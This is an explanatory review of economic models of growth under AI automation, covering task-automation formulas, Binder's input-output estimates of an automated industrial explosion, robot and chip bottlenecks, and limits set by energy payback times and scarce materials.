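Trammell and Korinek report that updating these tests to 2025 doesn't change the conclusions. The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way, but their projected dates for one are less reliable because they come from extending slow trends. Trammell and Korinek also point out that national statistics would give little warning if an explosion began inside AI research.

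Their condition is similar in that capital has to become a close enough substitute for labour, with an elasticity of substitution above one. In the evidence they review, the elasticity is one or below, so the condition isn't met. They also find that automating production affects growth more reliably than automating research does. With standard estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find, automating research alone would raise long-run growth from a third to half of the rate of population growth.

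Erdil and Besiroglu find that, given the same estimates for research, growth explodes if doubling every input that investment can increase raises output by at least 60%. Today investment can increase capital but not labour, and in the production function above, doubling capital raises output by 26%. If investment could also increase labour by building machines that do workers' jobs, doubling both would raise output by close to 100%, less any reduction due to scarce land and resources.

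A newer paper, *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), models how data let machines take over tasks. Doing a task produces data, the data make machines better at it, and better machines do more of it. If the stock of capital is fixed, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power of time, so the last tasks take very long to automate. For example, if the share were 10% after ten years, it might reach 1% only after a hundred. If the economy can also accumulate capital, growth explodes in finite time even when tasks are strong complements. Economies do accumulate capital, so the open question is whether enough data would eventually make machines competitive at every task, which the model assumes but nobody has shown for plumbing or childcare.

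### Automating 95% of tasks

Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly across them, and each task initially produces 1 unit of output. Machines then take over 95 of the tasks and can do unlimited amounts of each. All the workers move to the five remaining tasks, which are the bottleneck. Those tasks now have 20 times as many workers and produce 20 times as much.

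If the economy combines tasks in fixed proportions, total output equals the output of the scarcest task, so it rises 20-fold.

If the elasticity is 0.5, total output is 1 divided by the average of 1/x, where x is the output of each task. 1/x is zero for the 95 unlimited tasks and 1/20 for each of the other five. The average across all 100 tasks is therefore 5/20 divided by 100, or 1/400, so output rises 400-fold.

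In general, output rises by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)), where f is the share of tasks left to people and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu derive an equivalent formula and give an example in which 10% of tasks are left to people and the elasticity is 0.5, so output rises 100-fold. They cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between capital and labour in the United States. At 0.8, automating 95% of tasks would raise output about three million-fold, but this result reflects the formula's sensitivity to its inputs more than the behaviour of any real economy.

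Growth then stops until machines take over more tasks. Halving the share of tasks left to people, to 2.5%, would double output again with fixed proportions, or quadruple it with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The growth rate depends on how long this transition takes, and a 400-fold rise in output is explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition only if it happens within about 23 years.

These gains may be overstated because they assume that output of the automated tasks is unlimited and that everyone moves to the remaining jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output would rise only about ten-fold if machines did ten times as much of each automated task as people had done. If output of those tasks were unlimited but nobody moved, total output would rise 20-fold instead of 400-fold at the same elasticity, and it wouldn't rise at all with fixed proportions.

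*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that human checking will be the last bottleneck, holding back a singularity even if AI does 99% of the work. This bottleneck would prevent infinite growth, but by the same arithmetic, output could still rise 100-fold with human and AI work in fixed proportions.

### The case for slow growth

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade (Jones and Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026). He combined evidence on how many tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it saves on them (*Bridging Distant Ideas*, 2026). For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks that make up 5% of the economy, productivity would rise once by 0.75%, which is less than 0.1% a year over ten years.

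This argument is strong because it relies on evidence from existing tools rather than guesses about future ones, but that is also its main limitation. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, point out that low estimates consider only models such as GPT-4, while high ones assume AI that can do nearly any intellectual task. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every seven months, so a count of affected tasks goes out of date quickly. The count is uncertain even for existing tools. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices of data and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year.

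#### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast-growing productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, and people don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower prices, so slow-growing industries take a larger share of spending and pull down average growth. Nordhaus found this pattern in 89 categories of US consumption since 1929, though it had slowed growth by only about 0.1% a year.

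Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have missed 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Growth has nevertheless stayed steady because the remaining human tasks, which they call weak links, limit total output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 in Jones and Tonetti's simulation. Their evidence is weaker than the precise figures suggest, because they identified which tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, a step they call heroic.

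Weak links slow growth only until they are automated. If machines take over 1% of today's tasks every year and the elasticity is 0.5, the formula from the 95% example gives growth of about 2% a year at the start, 4% when half the tasks remain and 40% when 5% remain. We would therefore see decades of steady growth whether or not a sharp acceleration followed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) adds that companies have strong reasons to aim research at the worst bottlenecks, whereas Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks. Coey also suggests counting AI systems as a separate kind of labour that investment can increase. These are good objections, but he concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

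#### Slow adoption

Even complete automation might take so long that growth never looks explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that a 10,000-fold rise in output would fall short of 30% growth a year if it took 80 years; the average would be about 12%. They think general-purpose robotics or regulation could plausibly cause such a delay. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a related point about essential physical tasks, which people keep doing if computing power is limited and automating the tasks takes a great deal of it. If computing power is unlimited, people keep such a task permanently only if no amount of computing can automate it.

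Erdil and Besiroglu reply that full automation would plausibly take at most about 30 to 40 years from when AI first noticeably affects growth. They base this on forecasts of how much more computing power the hardest tasks need than the easiest. These forecasts are little help in estimating how long it takes to build robots, rewire factories or change safety rules, so the argument is stronger for office work than for mining.

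#### GDP and physical output

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up goods and services at market prices, so a product that becomes very cheap counts for very little. The cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, according to Nordhaus, and US productivity growth slowed during the later decades of that period. The same could happen with manufacturing. If physical goods made up 20% of the economy and services 80%, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, a thousand-fold increase in the output of goods with no change in services would raise total output by only 25%.

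Sceptics can use this to argue that automation will disappoint. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that statistical agencies have measured growth without much bias, and that including free digital content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. For self-replicating machines, however, tonnes of machinery and watts of power matter more than GDP. A forecast of 2.5% GDP growth doesn't rule out a thousand-fold increase in machinery, if there is demand for it. Rapid GDP growth also doesn't prove that physical industry is expanding, since people might spend the money on medicine or software.

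### Published scenarios side by side

O'Neill and colleagues plot five published scenarios for income per person up to 2050 on a single chart, ranging from an intelligence explosion to human extinction. People who use growth models disagree just as widely. For example, in the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to happen earlier.

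| Source | Main assumption | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Recent AI tools, over ten years | Less than 0.1 points a year added to productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same question, different data choices | 0.7 points a year added |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Automation continues as it has since 1950 | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | The whole economy automates like the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
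| Bayesian Investor | Earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti consider | At least 30% a year by 2040 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI broadly able to replace human labour | Above 30% a year; about even odds of this by 2100 |
| Hanson | Machines can do any job and keep getting cheaper | 45% a year, no date |

The rows mostly concern different questions. Acemoglu's figure covers existing tools and Hanson's covers machines that can do everything, so both could be right, decades apart. The most informative comparison is between Jones and Tonetti's two cases, which use the same model but differ in how fast automation proceeds. The infinite income calls for the same caution as any other infinity in a growth model, but the contrast between the cases shows that the equations allow almost any outcome without a measurement of how quickly machines are taking over the hardest tasks.

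### Energy, materials and space

The equation Y = AK has no term for natural resources such as land, minerals or energy. Models that include them usually give them a small, constant share of income. Trammell and Korinek use 5% and find that full automation would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold. In their formula, if technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by about 1.5% a year now and 20% a year after full automation.

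A constant share means that producers can always substitute something else for a scarce resource at some price, which may be too optimistic. Trammell and Korinek note that energy is hard to replace over short periods, and that the substitutes people find over longer periods come from continuing research. If resources are strict complements to other inputs, output could eventually grow only as fast as people learned to use resources more efficiently.

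Nordhaus is optimistic about efficiency because the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. Heavy industry can improve its efficiency far less, since chemistry sets a minimum energy for separating a metal from its ore. O'Neill and colleagues also warn that efficiency gains tend to make people produce and consume more, so total resource use may rise anyway.

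Land could run short before energy does. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that about 1.5 million of the world's roughly 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. An economy 400 times as large, with the same output per square kilometre of built-up land, would cover 600 million square kilometres, more than the Earth's surface including the oceans. With the same energy use per unit of output, it would need about 4% of the sunlight that strikes the planet.

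## How fast an automated industry could copy itself

Industries depend on each other's products, but the equation Y = AK leaves this out by treating all capital as interchangeable. A steel mill, for example, needs ore, electricity, rolling machinery and a building, all of which come from other industries. How fast the whole network could copy itself therefore depends on what each industry needs from the others.

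*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government statistics to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year without any new technology beyond the automation itself. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. An industrial explosion is the feedback loop in which automated factories build more automated factories. Binder gives the calculation in a series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

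### Balancing what industry makes and needs

The calculation uses three tables. For each dollar of an industry's yearly output, they record:

- **A**, the goods it uses up, such as the steel in a car (this A has nothing to do with the A in Y = AK);
- **D**, the goods it needs to replace equipment and buildings that wear out;
- **B**, the stock of equipment and buildings it must have in place.

Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Production uses up Ax and wear uses up Dx, which leaves x − Ax − Dx for building new capacity. If every industry is to grow at the rate g, the economy has to add gBx of equipment and buildings each year. With no consumption and no foreign trade, the two amounts must be equal:

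(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged.

An economy with a single industry might use up 50 cents of goods and lose 10 cents to wear for each dollar of output, leaving 40 cents to invest. If each dollar of yearly output needs 60 cents of equipment, the economy grows at g = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 a year and doubles in about one year.

With two industries, growth also depends on how machines are divided between them. Suppose each machine can make either one unit of steel or one new machine a year, a new machine contains half a unit of steel, and nothing wears out. An economy with three machines grows fastest if one makes steel and two make machines. It then adds two machines in a year, a growth rate of 0.67. If two machines make steel and one makes machines, steel piles up and the growth rate is 0.33.

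The same reasoning works for hundreds of industries. For any mix of outputs, growth is limited by whichever good is in shortest supply relative to what growth requires. Shifting production towards that good speeds up growth until every good is equally scarce. Further changes to the mix can't speed up growth, because making more of one good would leave less of another. The economy is then growing at the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate possible if it reinvests all its output in the right proportions. Von Neumann also worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines.

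The equation has many solutions, but all except one would require some industry to produce a negative amount. The Perron–Frobenius theorem shows that the usable solution corresponds to the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B, which gives the capital needed per unit of net output, including suppliers' capital. That eigenvalue equals 1/g. In the one-industry example it is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 years.

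### Robots and computers as two more industries

Binder reduced the 2017 tables to 398 industries and counted about $34 trillion of capital, including public roads, water systems and power plants. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project US steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That is a good result for the method, but the economy Binder projected differs much more from the measured one than Leontief's did.

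To replace workers, Binder added an industry that makes robot bodies and another that runs data centres. A $30,000 robot works almost around the clock and does the physical work of about four people. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and does the mental work of about 130 people. Replacing a manual worker who costs $70,000 a year therefore takes roughly $11,000 of equipment. This is far less than in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, mainly because Binder's robot is cheaper and replaces several people.

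The table shows the annual growth rate as Binder adds one complication after another. "Emergency" means that plants run day and night, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. "All week" means that they never stop, which is a theoretical maximum.

| Complication added | Plants run as now | Emergency | All week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: labour is free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
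| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to install | 0.45 (doubles in 1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

These are continuous rates, so an economy growing at 0.59 would be 80% larger after a year. Binder expects an autonomous economy to fall between the last two columns. The figures assume machines age at the same rate however hard they work. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate would drop by about 0.025 in the emergency case and 0.09 if plants never stopped.

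Consumption makes the largest difference, but the tables can't show how much people would choose to consume. Binder used a standard economic model of saving for the bottom row. He expects competition between countries and companies to keep reinvestment high.

Unlike the present economy, the fastest-growing one would mostly make heavy equipment for producing more heavy equipment. Machinery would rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to almost 20%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%.

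### Delays, costlier robots and other countries

A factory that takes two years to build produces nothing in the meantime, which is expensive in an economy that could have doubled by then. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows the effect with a simple equation. If capital could grow at the rate a without any delay, and new capital starts work only after a delay τ, the growth rate is the solution of

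g = a × e^(−gτ)

In the one-industry example, a one-year delay lowers g from 0.67 to 0.43 and lengthens the doubling time to 1.6 years. Making the machines ten times as productive would then raise g only to about 1.5, because the delay stays the same.

In the full model, Binder tests delays of up to two years for buildings and six months for equipment. The longest delays lower the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.46, before accounting for mining costs or consumption. Because builders use materials gradually, the effective delay is roughly half the construction time, so the six months he assumes for buildings in the main results correspond to about a year of construction. Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so his assumption is optimistic by present standards but not absurd.

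Robots and computing could also cost much more than Binder assumes. If both cost ten times as much, the emergency rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy still doubles in 1.5 years. That is reassuring about the price of robot bodies but less so about computing, because the plausible range in his source for the computing power of a human brain spans a factor of 10,000.

He also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, using coarser tables of 45 industries. He left out the United Kingdom because of a problem in its capital data, and Ireland because multinational companies inflate its measured output by shifting profits there. Growth rates in the other countries range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, and the US rate is 0.54 on these tables. The similarity makes it unlikely that a quirk of US accounting produced the main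 result. But these countries all use much the same industrial technology, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether that technology could run without people.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no country has one. An economy that devotes 1.1% of its output to machinery can't immediately raise that share to 17%, because expanding machinery production takes machinery. People still need food, housing and electricity during the change.

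As a rough calculation, suppose investors put a fixed share i of today's output into an autonomous sector every year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at the rate g. Its net output matches that of today's economy after ln(1 + 1/i)/g years. With g at 0.59, that takes about four years if 10% of output is invested, eight years with 1%, and twelve with 0.1%. Cutting investment from 10% to 0.1% only triples the wait because most of the sector's growth comes from reinvesting its own output.

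Binder modelled the transition in more detail, with 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it already has. In the model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two. It grows slowly because it is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital to expand. Robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

In the early years, physical goods would become more expensive as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, and factories might hire more people before they needed fewer. The model is optimistic in assuming that a planner coordinates investment across the whole economy. Companies that misjudged demand or waited for one another would take longer. The model also counts time only from when full automation is already available.

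### Davidson and Hadshar's estimate

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, divide the process into three stages. They call their analysis a rough research note.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for instance by watching them through cameras and advising them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from better individual work, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. The tripling looks high, because *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that the best plants produce only about 50% more than average ones from the same inputs, and that AI could close only about a third of that gap.

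In the second stage, robots replace human workers and factories can reproduce without people. In the third stage, which is much more speculative than the others, microscopic machines build things atom by atom.

For the start of the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how quickly the number of robots could double in two ways.

1. **Factories.** US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value were new capital, the capital would double in about two years. They assume that better management by AI would shorten this to a year or less.
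2. **Humanoid robots.** A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average manual worker would do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robots would soon need new factories, and building those quickly is expensive, which lengthens the doubling time to one or two years. Savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about a year.

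They trust the factory estimate more but settle on "a few years, rather than months or decades", which is longer than either calculation gives. For comparison, the world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have at times doubled in about two years.

The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt with suggesting the factory method, and Binder's series grew out of a project that Arnscheidt had contributed to. Both estimates divide the output of existing factories by the capital in them and assume that those factories could run without people, so any error in that assumption would affect both.

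#### Acceleration through learning

Binder's main calculation keeps technology fixed, whereas Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up. Products tend to get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, a pattern known as a learning curve. Robots that cost half as much can reproduce twice as fast, and based on data from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost to halve with every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

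If the first three doublings take a year each, and each later set of three takes half as long as the set before, infinitely many doublings take only six years. This is hyperbolic growth again, and here too the model stops working before growth becomes infinite. Davidson and Hadshar extrapolate from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots today to the 10¹⁴ that they think the Earth could power. Their final doubling times range from a few days to less than a second, depending on the learning curve. Nobody can build a robot in less than a second, so the steepest learning curve can't continue that far.

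Learning would also have to lower the cost of everything else a factory needs. As they acknowledge, one type of equipment that stayed expensive could hold back the rest.

### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate a more realistic maximum speed. They exclude bacteria, which can double in hours, because bacteria may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, take about six weeks in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar therefore suggest that robots could double their numbers in days or weeks at the fastest.

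The word "bound" is too strong. An animal population that doubles in a day shows that complex objects can reproduce that fast, but it doesn't show that robots could match that rate or rule out machines that exceed it.

Flies and rats also have a great advantage over factories because their food contains ready-made sugars, fats and proteins. The equivalent for a robot would be a supply of finished motors and circuit boards. Plants are a fairer comparison because they have higher closure. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in less than two days, so high closure doesn't rule out fast growth.

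Finally, an industrial system has to produce mines, furnaces, cranes and power lines, each with its own supply chain, whereas a population of rats produces only rats. These examples show that physics allows doubling times much shorter than a year but, like living cells in general, they are weak evidence about how fast machines made of steel and silicon could copy themselves.

### Could chips hold everything back?

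Every robot needs chips, and chip factories are among the most complicated things people build. A Samsung engineer argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that these factories would expand only slightly faster with AGI, even if it came with capable humanoid robots. Production capacity for the most advanced chips is expected to grow by 14% a year, and the engineer thinks AGI would raise this to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two to three years. At 18.2%, capacity would double roughly every four years.

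The argument depends on steps in chipmaking that more intelligence can't easily shorten. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Each costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and install. Engineers then have to get defects on a new production line down to a low level, which has historically taken one to two years for the most advanced chips. To find the causes of defects, they have to run real silicon wafers through thousands of steps, and one run can take months. Replacing the workers wouldn't save much time because machines already do nearly everything in these factories except repairs.

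These are specific obstacles described by someone who works with them, so they deserve more weight than a general belief that AI will overcome them. The growth figures deserve less weight, since the engineer calls them "ultimately a guess". They also cover only two or three years, when today's suppliers are still the only ones. Binder's growth rate describes a later period, when the factories that make lithography machines and their parts multiply along with everything else.

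In that later period, slow chip production mainly causes a delay. At a growth rate of 0.59, capital that takes two years longer to become useful ties up about 3.3 times as many resources. That would severely slow growth if chips were a large part of the economy, but data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Growth remains fast even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much. Robots could also use older types of chip for many tasks.

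Binder's later, more detailed treatment of delays includes the time to start up chip factories and about 90 days to process an advanced wafer, but it leaves out waiting lists, on the grounds that a backlog of orders isn't part of the time needed to build something. That is right for steady growth, but it understates delays during the transition, when nearly every robot maker would be queuing for chips at once. Chips could plausibly add years to the first few doublings, even if they had little effect on the growth rate afterwards.

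### Tables from an economy run by people

Binder argues that his estimate is too low because the tables describe factories designed around human workers and their wages. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* recalculates growth for factories that no longer need people, still using only known technology.

Companies without human workers don't need offices, canteens, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Binder is most confident about this saving. By itself, it raises the growth rate to 0.88 in the emergency case, with construction as fast as the best current examples. Machines could also be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold during the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so nearly all of that durability is wasted.

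Cheap robot labour would also change production methods. For decades, US companies saved on wages by buying more machinery, which has more than halved the US economy's von Neumann rate since 1947. An old steel mill with many workers and little machinery could become the better choice if the workers were cheap robots. Binder therefore included production methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 as options in the model for 97 products that he could compare across those years.

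Binder's central estimate after these changes is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less secure than the results of Part 1, which rely mostly on measured quantities. For example, the AI model Claude supplied the limits on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become, without measurements to support them. He also hasn't recalculated the effect of resource depletion for the new methods.

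Using human-run factories as a guide could also overstate g. The tables record how much output a plant gets from its equipment while experienced people keep it working. These people notice a strange noise in a pump, or work out how to fit a part that arrived slightly the wrong size. The model assumes that robots and AI do this work equally well for every dollar of wages they replace. If they were worse at it, a plant would produce less from the same equipment, and g would fall in every row of the table.

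### Tasks that the tables hide

Even in tables with 398 industries, a single industry can cover thousands of products, from simple brackets to precision instruments that only a few companies can make. The tables show how many dollars an industry spends on a category of goods, but not whether one cheap item in that category is irreplaceable.

Finer tables don't solve this problem. For the United States, they give a higher growth rate than coarse ones, 0.61 instead of 0.54, because they separate industries that need little capital from those that need a lot. Neither version shows which tasks machines can't do. Any such task could be a weak link of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, however small its share of costs. The system would then lack full closure, and its growth would depend on how fast people could do that task.

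Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, which matches the fixed-proportions result for automating 95% of tasks. He expects that somebody would have automated the rest by then.

His arithmetic is sound, but a 20-fold expansion of industry, though enormous, is only a little over four doublings, or about five years at a growth rate of 0.59. The reply also assumes that people can easily switch jobs. Millions could do the missing tasks if these were driving or packing boxes, but if they were polishing lithography mirrors or diagnosing faults in a chip factory, the shortage would begin almost immediately. He expects somebody to automate the last tasks in time, but that is a forecast about robotics, and the input-output tables contain no evidence for it.

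### From possible to likely

Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series in the podcast episode *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. The person who shared the episode on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation.

Binder writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He says this may be right but is "a claim about technology rather than economics". His calculation does make it hard to reconcile full automation and high reinvestment with slow physical growth. But the dispute is also about economics, because consumption cuts the growth rate by 40% or more in his own table, and how much people consume is an economic question.

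He also argues that slow adoption would only delay an industrial explosion, and that regulation would fail because some country would always allow the robots. These are judgements about companies and governments, and they do not depend on the von Neumann rate. In August 2026, Binder thought that AI systems were still not close to AGI, and wrote that nobody knew whether it would arrive in 2030 or 2050.

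## Energy, materials and heat as limits on Earth

The input-output tables measure goods in dollars, so they can't show whether the Earth has enough sunlight, copper or land for another doubling of production. These limits apply however cheap labour becomes. Energy also limits how fast production can grow, because existing power plants have to supply the energy to build new ones.

### Energy payback time

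Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make, counting everything from the mine onwards, and delivers 10 megajoules a day. It returns the energy spent on it in ten days, which is its energy payback time, T. Even if an economy used all its power to make more panels, its power supply P could grow no faster than

dP/dt = P/T

The growth rate g therefore can't exceed 1/T, which in this example is 0.1 a day, or a doubling every seven days. Using any of the power for other purposes lengthens the doubling time.

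Building steel mills takes steel, and building machine tools takes machine tools. The time each industry needs to make as much of its own product as was used to build its equipment sets an upper limit on the von Neumann growth rate of the whole economy. In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculated these limits for an economy in which robots do all the work and plants run at their emergency rate. He found that with today's mix of energy sources, power plants would take about 30 days to generate as much electricity as was used to build them, and the whole economy could double in about seven months.

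Solar power changes this result because a solar farm takes a lot of energy to build before it produces any. A gas-fired plant has a short payback time because most of the energy it uses arrives later, as fuel. If today's solar panels supplied all the electricity, and electricity replaced fuel in every industry, the power sector's payback time would rise to 1.6 years. That alone would limit growth to 0.64 a year. The whole economy could grow at 0.48 a year at most, doubling every 17 months. In his August article, Binder puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

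### A solar system built to last one year

Much of the material in a solar panel is there to keep it working outdoors for 25 years. Fast growth makes such durability pointless, so Binder designed a system whose parts need to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which machines unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It contains two half-micrometre-thick layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light strongly. Aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres, and batteries made from iron ore store some of it for the night.

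The table shows the energy needed to build each part, per watt of average output. One megajoule per watt equals 11.6 days of output.

| Part of the system | Today's processes (MJ per watt) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ per watt) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Cables, converters and transmission lines | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Total | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Payback time | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |

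Nearly two-thirds of the energy goes into moving electricity and only about a sixth into the panels, so the payback time depends strongly on distance. It is about 4 days if the factories are next to the panels and 28 days if they are 3,000 kilometres away.

A payback time of 10.4 days would allow a doubling every week if the factories cost nothing, but building them takes energy too. In a slow-growing economy, an aluminium smelter turns out metal for decades, so the energy that went into the smelter adds very little to each tonne. In an economy growing at the rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old and has produced far less. Binder went through 36 processes and estimated how long each plant must run before the energy passing through it matches the energy that built it. An aluminium smelter needs 16 days and a factory for silicon power switches needs 151. With these costs included, the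 payback time in days becomes

T = 10.4 + 154g

where g is the growth rate per day. Setting g equal to 1/T gives 0.054 a day, or a doubling every 13 days.

| What the calculation includes | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|
| The solar system alone | 7 days |
| The solar system and delays in making its parts | 9 days |
| The solar system and its factories, without delays | 13 days |
| The solar system, its factories and all these delays | 16 days |
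| The solar system and factories as equipment-heavy as today's, without delays | 32 days |

These figures are the shortest doubling times for the energy system, not forecasts of how fast an economy would grow. Robots, vehicles and chips need longer supply chains, and Binder thinks these could plausibly limit growth more tightly than energy does.

Parts of the design also exist only in laboratories. Manufacturers don't yet make double-layer perovskite cells at commercial scale. The batteries need an iron-based catalyst to work for a year, but researchers have tested it only for hundreds of hours. The AI model Claude helped with the design, sized the factories and estimated how long they take to build. The figure of 16 days is therefore much less certain than it looks. The last row of the table is better evidence because it uses the amount of equipment in real factories, and it still gives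 a doubling time of about a month.

Few people have attempted this kind of calculation. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* could name only one public example of exploratory engineering with explicit assumptions about AI, which was Binder's.

### The minimum energy for making materials

Better technology could shorten the payback time further, but not by much. Metals mostly occur in nature as compounds with oxygen or sulphur, and turning those compounds into metal takes a minimum amount of energy whatever the process. Chemists calculate this minimum from the Gibbs free energy, the useful work a chemical change requires or can supply. The minimum is 29 megajoules per kilogram for aluminium, which takes 76 today, and 6.6 for steel, which takes 13.

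The room for improvement is smaller than these gaps suggest, because today's figures include heat that power stations waste generating electricity. The best iron and aluminium plants already use at most about twice the minimum energy, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio. If every material in Binder's design took only the minimum energy to produce, the payback time would fall from 10.4 to 3.4 days.

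Binder reduced the payback time from about a year to ten days mainly by using less material, but material use can't be cut indefinitely. The perovskite must be thick enough to absorb the light, and a thinner cable would overheat. The strength of chemical bonds limits how much energy a kilogram of battery can store. Microscopic machines would face the same limits if they had to store power overnight or send it across a country. A panel installed at sunset also produces nothing until morning, a delay that no technology can remove.

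The minimum energy needed to make copper is, unusually, below zero, because the sulphur in its usual ore releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than it takes to free the metal. Making copper still uses a lot of energy, because miners have to dig up and crush about 200 tonnes of rock for every tonne of metal.

### Which elements run short

Binder also compared the materials his design would need with the known supply. The table gives amounts in millions of tonnes. Reserves are deposits that companies could mine profitably now, while resources also include poorer and less certain deposits. A petawatt is 1,000 terawatts, and panels covering all the land on Earth would produce 6 petawatts.

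| Element | Needed for 100 terawatts | Needed for 1 petawatt | Needed for 6 petawatts | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | no figure |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | over 90,000 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | no figure |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | over 350 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | over 260,000 |

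Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves before solar output reached 100 terawatts, about five times present energy use. Neither shortage looks like a firm limit. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, at a higher price, and only the perovskite layer needs caesium, so it should be possible to make that layer from other materials. At 1 petawatt, the solar cells would need about twice the reserves of tin and nickel, and 90% of those of copper.

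Binder writes that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land. That depends on undiscovered copper. The resources in the table would be enough for about 1.7 petawatts of panels, which would cover less than a third of the land. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* quotes an estimate of 5 to 6 billion tonnes, including undiscovered deposits, which would be roughly enough to cover all of the land. Aluminium could replace most of the copper in any case. An aluminium wire carrying the same current is thicker but weighs about half as much, and aluminium makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust.

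The table also includes only the material needed to build the system once. To keep replacing panels that last a year, a fleet of this size would have to recycle nearly all their scarce elements.

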